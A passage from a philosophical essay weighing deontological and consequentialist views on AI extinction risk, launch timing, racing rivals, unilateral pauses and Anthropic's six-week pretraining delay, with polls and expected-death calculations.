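In other industries, regulators, not individuals, set such limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing shouldn't exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. It also cites the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A single 2% risk is 200 times the higher yearly nuclear limit and 20,000 times the lower one, and the AI risk would be to everyone at once. These limits apply to industries with long records of accidents, so they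 can't simply be carried over to AI, but it would be strange if the limit for killing everyone were so much looser.

### What the public would accept

A survey of Americans by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that a majority thought expert-level AI should never be developed, or should be developed only after people had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. Half thought that advanced AI developed without proper safeguards was very likely to do significant harm.

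In September 2026, Public First polled Americans about AI for Politico. According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), 78% saw at least some risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 48% agreed with pausing the development of more advanced systems, while 31% wanted it to continue. Respondents were more evenly divided when safety meant falling behind other countries, with 43% accepting that and 37% willing to take the risk to keep the United States in the lead.

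Other polls that month had similar results. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

The timing may have affected the answers. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) describes an online panic in early September, when millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the risk of extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports less urgency in a poll of 3,008 registered voters from a few months earlier: 27% thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

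That indifference doesn't necessarily mean people accept the risk. They may neglect a danger because they feel unable to do anything about it or haven't thought about it much, and a doctor couldn't treat either as a patient's consent. The surveys also don't show the highest probability of extinction that people would accept, so there is no public figure to compare with Aaronson's 2%. But they do make it hard for a company to claim that Americans have already agreed to go ahead at full speed.

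### Nobody consents to an asteroid

A defender of the cause-neutral view can point out that nobody consented to ageing or to the risk of natural extinction either. If the lack of consent were what made a danger bad, asteroids would be as objectionable as AI. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks consent affects how bad an outcome is. But consent usually matters because it gives someone permission to act, which doesn't apply to asteroids. A surgeon must ask a patient with heart disease for consent before operating, even though the patient never consented to the disease.

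Doctors sometimes operate without consent when a patient is unconscious and will die before anyone can ask him. If an asteroid were about to wipe out humanity next month and only a dangerous AI system could deflect it, a company might defend launching the system in the same way. But today's background extinction risk is far too low for that defence, and there is time to ask people for their consent.

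The point about natural risk works better against people who assume that waiting needs no justification. When people ask what gave OpenAI the right to release its models, Aaronson asks what right anyone has to take them away. A dying patient who wants a risky operation hasn't agreed to wait, and it won't console her to hear that her illness has a natural cause. But her consent would normally allow a surgeon to risk only her own life, while developing AI would risk everyone else's too.

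## Does the difference bind only developers, or governments and bystanders too?

A surgeon must not operate on a patient who refuses, but it is less clear whether a colleague should stop the operation if she thinks it will save the patient's life. Similarly, the moral reasons against causing extinction might apply only to the companies that build dangerous AI, or they might also affect what governments should permit and which dangers a charity should try to reduce.

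Many deontologists explain constraints by saying that people have a special responsibility for their own acts. On this agent-relative view, the cause of extinction could be decisive for an AI developer, who would have killed everyone, but irrelevant to almost everyone else.

### Killing once to prevent five killings

A constraint against killing forbids you to kill one person even if this would prevent five other murders. Philosophers now call this the paradox of deontology, because if killing is so bad, it seems that people should want as little of it as possible. Robert Nozick asked whether such a rule was irrational, and Samuel Scheffler pressed the question in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982).

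AI companies could face a version of it. Suppose five careless companies are each about to launch a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone. A sixth company can stop them all by launching first, also at a 1% risk. If the five risks are independent, their combined risk is about 4.9%, so the sixth company would remove almost five times as much risk as it created. It can't justify holding back by saying that killings are worse than natural deaths, because the five companies would be killing people too. Counting violated rights as bad outcomes doesn't justify holding back either, since the launch would make violations less likely.

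Deontologists have explained the constraint by focusing on either the would-be killer or the would-be victim. Cox and Hammerton's *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints* (2021) cites influential accounts by Thomas Nagel and Frances Kamm.

Nagel's explanation is agent-focused. Someone who intends a death, even for a good purpose, has to let that aim guide her actions, so if the victim starts to recover, she must make him worse. Nagel thought it especially wrong to pursue evil in this way. But the sixth company doesn't aim at anyone's death and would do all it could to prevent one. To condemn its launch, an agent-focused deontologist has to rely on the simpler idea that people are more responsible for what they do than for what they fail to prevent.

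The idea that you have a special responsibility for your own acts has trouble with past acts. Suppose a woman has poisoned five people and can save them only by cutting up a sixth for an antidote. If her aim should be to kill as few people as possible, she ought to kill the sixth, yet most people would say she must not. An AI company would face a similar choice if it could neutralise the dangerous system it launched last year only by launching another dangerous one. An agent-focused deontologist can reply that the constraint governs what you do now, but then it is hard to see why your special responsibility for your acts should count for so little once they are in the past.

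Kamm's explanation of the constraint against killing focuses on the victim. If it were permissible to kill one person to prevent five killings, everybody would be less inviolable, meaning others could permissibly kill them in more circumstances. The five who die under the constraint keep their inviolability, because their killers act wrongly. Shelly Kagan objected that if the killing were permissible, people would be less inviolable but more "saveable", and it isn't obvious which status is worth more.

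The victim-focused explanation also fits some AI cases badly. The woman with the poison would sacrifice one person for the sake of others, but the sixth company would endanger the same eight billion people it was protecting. It would cut each person's risk from 4.9% to 1%. Nobody could complain of being sacrificed for someone else, though they could complain that the company hadn't asked them.

### A separate ranking for each person

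Amartya Sen allowed the value of an outcome to depend on who is judging it. Douglas Portmore's *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011) defends a theory of this type. In his theory, what you should do depends on which outcomes you have most reason to prefer, and you may have more reason to prefer that you don't kill than that a stranger doesn't kill.

Suppose that launching an AI system creates a 1% chance of killing everyone but removes a 5% natural extinction risk, and that the developer should count deaths she causes ten times over. For her, launching is as bad as a 10% natural risk, so she should not launch. But launching is the better outcome from anyone else's position, where it is only as bad as a 1% natural risk.

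On this theory, a person can accept that everyone should bring about the outcome that ranks best from their own position and still reject the cause-neutral view. They need only say that the AI world is worse than the asteroid world from the standpoint of the people who would cause it, even if it is no worse from an impartial standpoint.

Some philosophers wouldn't call this consequentialism. Kieran Setiya's definition, which Chappell quotes in *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017), requires everyone to have the same preferences among outcomes. Chappell thinks the definition is both too strong and too weak.

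Muñoz (2020) raises a more serious objection in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, arguing that consequentialism is compelling because of a view of action that focuses on outcomes and so leaves no difference between killing and letting die. Someone who builds that difference back into the ranking of outcomes gives up the reason for being a consequentialist. This seems right about people who became consequentialists because they thought every death mattered equally, but it has less force against someone like Portmore, who starts from the thought that it can't be wrong to do what you have most reason to want.

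### The philanthropist's choice

Suppose a philanthropist has enough money to remove either a 1% chance that an asteroid kills everyone or a 1% chance that an AI company does. She has no connection with the company, and both projects are equally likely to work. On a purely agent-relative view, the company's special reason not to kill gives her no extra reason to stop it, so she might as well toss a coin, like the rescuer who can save only one of two hikers from a boulder.

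She might still have practical reasons to spend her money on stopping the asteroid and press the company to do its part, since the company has a duty to pay for its own safety measures and nobody is to blame for the asteroid. But if the company refuses, the people it endangers need protection as much as they would from an asteroid. Her position also changes if she made her fortune by investing in the company, because she then helped create the danger.

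The philanthropist's decision is harder if the two risks are linked. Suppose the company's launch would create the 1% risk but remove a 5% natural risk, and she could fund a campaign to stop the launch. If the company is wrong to launch, it isn't clear whether she should try to prevent it or be glad that the total risk will fall.

Mogensen discussed choices of this kind in "Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?" (2016). An optimific act has the best outcome, such as killing one person to save five. A bystander who stops the killing saves one person but leaves five to die, so the bystander may stand aside if the harm to the victim is the only reason to intervene. Anyone who objects must hold that there is always a further reason to prevent a wrong act, beyond the harm it does to its victims. Mogensen argues that it would be a mistake to value the prevention of wrongs in that way. If Mogensen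 is right, the philanthropist may let the launch go ahead, and in the simpler case the wrongness of endangering people gives her no extra reason to choose AI safety over asteroid defence.

Chappell's *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021) imagines a deontologist called Ard, who watches someone on a footbridge deciding whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. Ard shouts "Push!", but refuses to do it himself because it would be wrong. He admits that it would be just as wrong for the person on the bridge, but says this is no concern of his. Chappell finds this combination of attitudes absurd. A philanthropist who cheered on an AI launch she thought immoral would be taking much the same position as Ard.

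Ard's position may be less strange than it sounds. A commenter on Chappell's post mentions a hired bodyguard who must protect a client from a small injury even when he could instead save a stranger from a much worse one. An onlooker could sensibly regret that the bodyguard has this duty and still think he should carry it out. Chappell answers that a bodyguard has a special obligation to one client, which differs from a constraint that protects everyone.

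Setiya's "Must Consequentialists Kill?" (2018) defends the opposite view of bystanders. If you should not harm one person to benefit others, in general you should not want anyone else to do so. A bystander at the footbridge should therefore hope that nobody pushes. If the same principle covers risks, the philanthropist should hope that the company doesn't launch, even though more people would probably survive if it did.

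This doesn't mean that Setiya would have her choose AI safety over asteroid defence when the risks are unconnected. On the reading in Chappell's *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017), Setiya holds that an ordinary killing is roughly as bad as an accidental death, and that only a narrower class of killings, such as those meant to prevent greater harm, is much worse. Portmore's *Consequentializing Constraints* describes a similar position about promises, on which everyone should give priority to stopping people from breaking a promise in order to prevent other broken promises. Applied to AI, this would make it more urgent to stop a company that takes a 1% risk to protect humanity than one that takes the same risk for profit, which is hard to believe.

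Nanyang Technological University's *Preference and Prevention* (2022) summarises Chappell's related argument about attempts at preventing killings, which may fail. Setiya's bystander prefers five killings to one killing that prevents the five. Suppose someone kills the one but fails to prevent the other five, so six people die. This is clearly the worst outcome, yet it is only one killing worse than the five killings the bystander prefers. Successful prevention ranks between these two outcomes, so the difference between success and failure must matter less than a single killing, although five lives depend on it.

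Setiya's defence is that when five people will die unless someone kills a sixth, the situation is already as bad as if the five were going to die, so killing the sixth only adds another victim. In a comment on Chappell's 2017 post, Setiya adds that the results seem odd only because people make false assumptions about how the badness of an outcome depends on the badness of its parts. Even if this is right, the five survive if the sixth is killed, and it is hard to see why an impartial bystander should give that so little weight.

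Another commenter's example suggests that bystanders can sometimes hope for a wrong act. Six people each plan a murder for fun, and if the sixth succeeds, the other five will fail. Chappell agrees that an impartial bystander should apparently prefer the single murder. In one respect, the AI launch is more like this case than the footbridge case, because the protection it offers doesn't depend on anyone's death. The philanthropist can therefore think the company has no right to launch and still have no reason to pay to stop it, at least if she is confident the launch will reduce the total danger.

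### Can a government merely allow deaths?

Governments are less free than a philanthropist to treat a danger as outside their responsibility. Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argue that the distinction between acts and omissions doesn't suit the state at all. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that each execution prevents about 18 murders, a figure from one study. Steiker, in *No, capital punishment is not morally required*, says there are powerful reasons to reject the research behind such claims, but the moral argument doesn't depend on the figure being correct.

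A government has to adopt some set of punishments for murder. If a set without the death penalty leads to more murders, choosing it is as much an act as choosing executions. Sunstein and Vermeule allow that the distinction between acts and omissions might make sense for private people, who would lose much of their liberty if they always had to help others. But officials can't complain that protecting citizens interferes with their private lives. Sunstein and Vermeule conclude that if executions save enough lives, the state may be obliged to carry them out.

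By the same reasoning, a government that permits a dangerous AI launch and a government that neglects asteroid defence have both chosen a policy that leaves people in danger, so neither can excuse itself by saying it did nothing. If Sunstein and Vermeule are right, governments should take something close to the cause-neutral view even if developers should not.

Lee, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, replies that Sunstein and Vermeule attack the wrong distinction. Deontologists care about the difference between doing and allowing harm, and someone can allow harm by acting, as you do when you phone your accountant to cancel a donation. If the state executes a man, it starts the sequence that kills him, but if it fails to deter a murderer, the murderer starts the sequence that kills the victim. Lee adds that Sunstein and Vermeule's argument proves too much. Congress repealed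 federal speed limits in 1995, and researchers later attributed 12,545 deaths over ten years to the repeal. If the government killed those people, it might have a duty to impose absurdly low limits.

However, Lee doubts that the distinction between doing and allowing is enough to answer them. In one of Lee's examples, a prison guard tells a prisoner that he will free five children if she shoots a man. If the children are strangers, perhaps she must refuse. If they are her own, she fails in one of her duties whatever she does, and her duty to protect them might outweigh her duty not to kill. A government likewise has a duty to protect its citizens, so it can't treat their deaths as a stranger could.

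This duty has limits. Lee also thinks a father may not kill someone to get organs for his five children. A government that approved a dangerous AI system to cure its own citizens would also put billions of foreigners at risk, and they could reasonably compare it to a father who killed to save his children.

Steiker's reply helps less with AI. She objects that the state kills purposefully when it executes someone, but not when it fails to deter a murder. That distinction doesn't separate an asteroid from a licensed AI system, because nobody in government would intend deaths from either. Steiker also does not dispute Sunstein and Vermeule's general premise about government. She objects mainly to extending it from civil regulation, where she finds it more acceptable, to criminal punishment, and licensing an AI company is a form of civil regulation.

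Another reply, *Killing in Good Conscience*, argues that Sunstein and Vermeule's logic would justify many injustices by the state besides executions. A government that accepted this logic without limit could itself launch a dangerous AI system whenever its officials predicted a small net gain in safety. This is a good reason to distinguish between governments as protectors and governments as developers. The cause of a danger seems to matter little when governments decide whether to protect people from it, but when they build or pay for dangerous systems, they are developers, and the objections to endangering people apply to them too.

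International law may also require governments to protect people from extinction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) argues that the right to life obliges states to regulate the extinction risk from AI, even without scientific certainty about its size. The paper relies on the precautionary principle, which holds that states should not wait for certainty before acting to prevent harm that could be irreversible. It argues that the principle now covers any existential risk to humanity. A duty this broad would presumably extend to asteroids, so it supports protecting people from AI but doesn't show that AI deserves priority over an equal natural risk.

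### Does a ban block a rescue?

If an AI company could cure dying patients and the government banned advanced AI, the patients could argue that the ban harmed them, rather than merely allowing them to die of ageing or disease as people do now. In a similar case, many deontologists would say that you harm a drowning man if you hold back a lifeguard who is swimming towards him. You didn't put him in the water, but he would have lived if you had stayed out of the way.

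On Woollard's account, removing a barrier to harm merely allows the harm if the barrier belongs to you, as your own donation does. A government doesn't own a company's AI system, so it can't easily claim that banning the system merely allows harm to patients. Officials might reply that the cure doesn't exist yet, so a ban only prevents it from being developed. But the drowning man doesn't have the lifeguard's help yet either, and holding the lifeguard back still does him harm.

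If a ban does harm and permission merely allows it, the extra weight that deontologists give to doing harm counts against the ban. Take Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching, with 40 years of life lost if the launch fails and 1,360 gained if it succeeds. If x is again the chance that the system kills everyone, a government that counted the years lost through its ban ten times over could impose the ban only if

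x × 40 > 10 × (1 − x) × 1,360,

which requires an AI risk above 99.7%. A consequentialist who made the same comparison would support the ban at any risk above 97%. A developer who gave the same extra weight to deaths from her own system would have to hold back at 77%. So at a risk of 90%, the developer would be wrong to launch and the government would be wrong to stop her. (All these figures ignore the option of waiting until AI is safer.)

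That conclusion is hard to accept, and Foot's case of the narrow path suggests why it is wrong. Suppose a police officer stops the driver from running over one person to save the five. The officer has blocked a rescue, but the five had no right to a rescue that would kill someone else. Similarly, if a company has no right to endanger everyone, the government doesn't wrong the patients by stopping it. Whether a ban does wrongful harm therefore depends on whether the launch would be permissible, which we can't settle by calling the ban a blocked rescue.

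This defence applies only to the dangerous systems that a ban stops. If the law also forbids medical software that endangers nobody, the government is like someone holding back a lifeguard whose path is clear. It would then need a strong justification, for example that inspectors can't tell the safe systems from the dangerous ones.

### A crime of endangering humanity

In "Endangering Humanity: An International Crime?" (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon argues for a new international crime called postericide, which people would commit by intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near-extinction of humanity. Because creating the danger would itself be the crime, prosecutors could act before a catastrophe, which might leave no courts to try anyone.

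The proposal assumes that someone is to blame for an extinction risk. No one causes an asteroid strike, and a person who crosses a street and starts a world war through a freak chain of events isn't reckless. Officials who cancelled an asteroid defence programme are a harder case. Criminal law sometimes punishes people for failing to act when they had a duty to, so a court that took a government's duty to protect seriously might convict them, but one that considered only whether they had created the danger would not.

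One can support such a law without thinking that human-caused extinction is worse than natural extinction. A cause-neutral consequentialist might want it purely as a deterrent, but she would disagree with a deontologist about which launches to punish. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A company that had warned its investors about extinction could hardly claim that it didn't know of the danger, so it would have to argue that the risk was justified because its system removed a larger one. The court would then have to decide whether exchanging a larger risk for a smaller one is a defence.

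## What does each view advise about speeding up AI?

Suppose a company has built an AI system that would end deaths from everyday causes if it worked as intended. Launching it today carries a 5% chance of killing everyone. If the company waits five years, safety research will cut that chance to 2%. Meanwhile, everyday causes kill 0.8% of humanity each year, and the natural extinction risk is 1 in 87,000 a year. No other company can build such a system, and this one must launch it either today or in five years.

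Someone who counts only extinction should wait. Waiting removes three percentage points of AI risk and adds about 0.006 points of natural risk, so the reduction is roughly 500 times the increase. With Ord's figures for all dangers other than AI, the added risk is a third of a point, still far less than three.

The answer changes if everyday deaths count equally. Launching today means 400 million expected deaths. If the company waits, 320 million people die before the launch, and the 2% risk to the other 7.7 billion adds about 154 million expected deaths. The total is about 474 million, so launching today is slightly better.

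Counting future generations again favours waiting. If humanity would otherwise last a million years with 130 million births a year, 130 trillion lives are at stake, and three percentage points of extinction risk equal an expected loss of 3.9 trillion lives. The everyday deaths during the wait hardly affect the total. They are fewer than the expected loss from the tiny natural extinction risk over the same period, which is about 7.5 billion lives.

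A deontologist might instead count only people now alive but weight deaths the company causes ten times as heavily. The company should also wait on that view. An absolute constraint forbids both launches if it covers risks as large as 2%.

| What counts | Launch today | Wait five years | Advice | Launching today wins if its risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 5% risk | 2.006% risk | Wait | 2.006% |
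| Deaths of people now alive | 400 million | 474 million | Launch today | 5.9% |
| Future generations too | 6.5 trillion lives | 2.6 trillion lives | Wait | 2.006% |
| Deaths of people now alive, with tenfold weight on those the company causes | equivalent to 4 billion | equivalent to 1.9 billion | Wait | 2.3% |
| An absolute constraint | Forbidden | Forbidden | Neither | Only a negligible risk would do |

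The last column varies only the risk of launching today. The one view that favours launching today would favour waiting if that risk were 6% instead of 5%. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, while Häggström puts the present risk well into double digits, so in practice someone who counts only present deaths can't be confident about either date.

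Other small changes also favor waiting. If research could cut the risk to 2% in less than about three years and ten months, waiting would mean fewer expected deaths. Waiting is also better if a death the company causes counts at least 1.3 times as much as one it allows. So someone can reject the launch even if they think killing is only slightly harder to justify than letting die.

The case for launching today also depends on how long people would live afterwards. Suppose AI gives everyone extra years of life. People who die during the wait lose only those extra years, whereas people killed in an extinction also lose the 40 years they already had left on average. Counted in years of life, launching today is better than waiting only if AI adds more than about 130 years to each life.

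Adding up deaths also hides the conflict between young and old. Waiting improves the chance of survival for anyone whose yearly chance of dying is below about 0.6%, a rate that people in rich countries reach in their fifties. Most people alive are younger than that. If everyone voted only on the basis of their own survival, the majority would probably choose to wait, even though launching today means fewer expected deaths.

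Choosing between two dates leaves out the option of never launching. If that option is included, a cause-neutral consequentialist can be more cautious than a deontologist. A consequentialist who counts only extinction has little reason to accept even the 2% risk, since natural risk takes about 1,750 years to add up to that much. The deontologist who gives killing ten times the weight could accept it, because everyone now alive will otherwise die of everyday causes.

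### If someone else will build it anyway

Real companies and countries have rivals. In September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers.

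A consequentialist counts only the difference that one developer makes. Let q be the chance that a rival launches today if the company waits, and r the risk that the rival's system kills everyone. Suppose also that the first launch settles the matter, because a safe system would prevent later dangerous ones. If the company waits, the extinction risk (ignoring the tiny natural risk) is

q × r + (1 − q) × 2%.

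If the rival's system is as dangerous as the company's own, r is 5%. Waiting then reduces the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.7% even if the rival is 90% likely to launch. If the rival is certain to launch, the risk is 5% whether or not the company waits. The likelihood of being replaced therefore gives the company a reason to hurry only if the rival's system would be more dangerous. If r is 8%, for example, launching first reduces the risk when q, the chance that the rival launches, is above 50%.

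If this company is replaceable, the case for launching to save lives is also weaker. Patients will get their cures without this company if a rival is going to launch today anyway.

*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, gives a reason to think that the replacement would be worse. Companies can reduce the danger by monitoring their systems more closely or delaying risky steps, but these precautions set a company back, so it needs a lead over its competitors to take them. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also thinks that AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years, so a pause now would waste the lead.

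This argument treats the rivals' progress as independent of the leader's, which is doubtful. When OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, other companies devoted substantial resources to the same approach. If followers learn what works by watching the leader, a pause by the leader slows them too, and q is lower than it appears.

Decker also objects that nobody will ever know that they have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. A pause until then would therefore never end. This is a good objection to waiting for proof, but the company in the example needs only good enough evidence that the risk has fallen from 5% to about 2%.

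Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the reasoning behind the race. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he argues that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. "We are the good guys, so we should get there first" fails this test, because every side believes it. Suppose three companies each put their own risk at 5% and their rivals' at 8%. At most one can be right that its system is the safest. If each expects the others to launch, all three will want to launch today, although each would prefer that all of them waited until the risk fell to 2%.

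A consequentialist can accept much of this, since the race is worse by her own standards, but she still has to decide what to do if the others won't stop. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. This risks a few months of the company's lead for a chance at a much longer delay by everyone. Irving warns that promising in advance to resume or stay stopped is harder than it sounds, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing.

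Many deontologists think that if it is wrong for an AI company to endanger everyone, it is still wrong when rivals are about to do the same. Similarly, an assassin still kills his victim even if a colleague would have fired a moment later, and an arms dealer shouldn't supply a murderous dictator just because a competitor would. But a deontologist who, like Unruh, gives extra weight only to acts that raise somebody's risk may have to permit a launch with a 5% risk of extinction that prevents one with an 8% risk, since it lowers the risk to every person alive.

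### The dispute about Anthropic

Anthropic's founders expected AI to be dangerous and decided to build it anyway. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of disaster depends on what builders and governments do, rather than being fixed. He thought a careful company could lower the total risk by publishing its safety methods and showing that responsible practices attract staff and customers. He admits that a leading company has more influence on its rivals, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

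Mikhail Samin, who wants all such companies to stop, questioned this reasoning on the forum LessWrong. Samin asked a defender of Anthropic whether being killed by OpenAI's system differs from being killed by Anthropic's, and what good it would do if Anthropic's came a bit earlier. Samin also denied that such AI is inevitable.

The question about who does the killing, used here against Anthropic, relies on something close to the cause-neutral view. Anthropic's defenders can agree that the two deaths would be equally bad and still argue that Anthropic makes both less likely. Whether it does depends on how far its methods spread to other companies and how much competition from Anthropic speeds those companies up, and both are hard to measure.

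Another critic in the discussion denied that a lower total risk would be enough to justify plans like Anthropic's. The critic argued that if several gangs plan to murder Bob, you may not try to murder him yourself by a method slightly less likely to succeed. A defender of such plans answered that a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a dying patient. The critic replied that surgeons need the patient's consent.

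The defender then proposed an exception to the usual rules. If a terrible outcome may well happen anyway, and you believe you can make it less likely even after allowing for your overconfidence, you may do things that also increase the danger in some ways. Countries that keep nuclear weapons while their enemies have them arguably rely on a similar exception. The defender would not excuse a company that could end the danger by stopping, but thought Anthropic could not end it that way.

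This exception suits the surgeon better than Bob's murderer, because neither the surgeon nor the company wants anyone to die. Its weakness is the condition about overconfidence, because the people who judge whether a company makes the world safer often work for it or own part of it. The critic thought rules against terrible acts were useful because people calculate so badly in such situations.

The two also disagreed about what would happen if Anthropic stopped. The defender expected other companies to carry on much as before. The critic thought a company giving up billions of dollars because it feared causing extinction would frighten the public and the staff of its rivals. If the critic is right, stopping could reduce the risk far more than just removing one competitor would.

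In autumn 2026, the argument resumed under the name SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander coined the term for the view that companies worried about extinction must stop even if they expect the race to continue, and that their worried employees should quit. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Scott Alexander's objection to this view: a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and persuading the most careful companies to stop would leave humanity worse off if the race went on without them. Mowshowitz accepts that a pause is unlikely and calls this Scott Alexander's strongest point, but he disagrees with the conclusion and expects that reasonable versions of SURA would help even if the race continued.

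Scott Alexander later compared stopping alone to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, answers with a story about Mexico. Drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it foils the cartels, should reward the citizens' militia or arrest them too.

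Pace's comparison is closer than the Ukraine one in one respect, because the militia creates the same kind of danger it claims to prevent, while Ukraine's army doesn't have a 5% chance of killing every Ukrainian. But Pace's story includes a government strong enough to stop both groups, and the AI race is hard to end because there is no such government. The story supports a law that applies to every company more clearly than it shows what one company should do without such a law.

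### Häggström's criticism of accelerating

The view that favours launching today in the five-year case resembles the one in Bostrom's paper on timing, where he considers only people now alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström attacks that paper and Amodei's earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, for encouraging a rush towards superintelligence.

Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom leaves future generations for later. Bostrom says openly that he is doing this, and Häggström thinks it lets him deny responsibility for reckless advice by calling it the result of a calculation from one perspective. Häggström thinks Bostrom should answer for his choice of what to publish first, since AI may kill everyone before he publishes the rest.

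In the five-year case, including the part left out of the analysis reverses the advice by an enormous margin. A philosopher may publish a partial analysis and label it as such, but a policymaker who read only the calculation about present deaths would reach a conclusion that many people who accept its arithmetic would reject.

Häggström also doubts that the calculation represents what people now alive want. He cares about future generations himself, while Bostrom's discussion of concern for others covers only existing people. He guesses that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, let alone 20% or 95%. If he is right, launching AI with a 5% chance of survival would be unacceptable to most of the people it is supposed to benefit. A defender of the calculation could reply that people are confused about what they want. Häggström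 calls that paternalism, and he doesn't favour this kind when it means a 95% chance that everyone dies.

The 95% figure is a somewhat unfair summary of Bostrom's advice, as Häggström partly acknowledges when he says that the results vary with the assumptions. In Bostrom's basic model, launching immediately at a risk that high makes sense only if waiting would make AI hardly any safer.

Häggström objects to Amodei's essay for a different reason. Amodei lists many ways AI could go terribly wrong, yet insists that pushing ahead is the only option and ends by declaring there is no time to lose. Häggström fears that someone who sees himself as leading humanity through danger will launch without asking anybody. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent first, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all.

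By September 2026, Amodei's position had moved somewhat closer to that of his critics. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up, but he still thinks that stopping would be neither feasible nor desirable.

### Six weeks without pretraining

Two months later, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

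The forecasters at the AI Futures Project were less impressed by the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in their model it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this is a slight underestimate. The two descriptions are compatible because other research at the company continues during the delay, so it can release its next product six weeks late and lose only a few days of progress towards dangerous AI.

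Other measures would delay AI for longer. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic continues the practice. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, research would continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap on the computing power companies use for capabilities research would gain about a year. All of these delays are much shorter than the five-year wait in the example.

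On each view, different facts determine whether the six-week delay was right. Someone who counts the deaths of people now alive needs to know how much safer the delay makes AI. If cures arrive two to three days later, between 340,000 and 510,000 people will die whom they could have saved. The delay is still justified on this view if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.006 percentage points, or 1 in 16,000. A small effect on progress is partly an advantage here, because the safety staff get six weeks of work while patients wait only a few days longer.

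Someone who counts only extinction can accept much smaller gains. Three extra days of natural risk add about a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction. What rivals do in those six weeks matters far more, because the delay could increase the total danger if it helped a more careless company take the lead. The same is true for someone who counts future generations, and both would want to know whether other companies would also delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after an earlier slowdown that pacing had to be predictable and verifiable across companies, and that they had to use the time for serious preventive controls.

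Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that anyone on track to destroy the world has an unconditional duty to take any chance to delay or prevent it, whatever rivals do. He objects that Amodei recommends waits of 60 to 90 days between models but won't adopt them unless competitors do. He calculates that 14-day waits would give humanity 84 more days if six more generations of models remain before Anthropic loses control.

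If a launch were almost certain to kill everyone, those 84 days would be worthwhile even if they made AI no safer, because eight billion people would live a little longer. At a 5% risk, a delay that left AI as dangerous as before would cause more deaths than it prevented. Häggström and Amodei therefore disagree partly about how likely the catastrophe is, and not only about whether a developer may take account of what rivals do.

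To a deontologist with an absolute constraint, the length of the delay doesn't matter if the model that Anthropic trains in January, or one it leads to, will still carry more than a negligible chance of killing everyone. The delay then only postpones the wrong, as if the driver on Foot's narrow path had stopped for a minute before running the person over. It would matter to her if the company used the time to find a way to avoid that risk.
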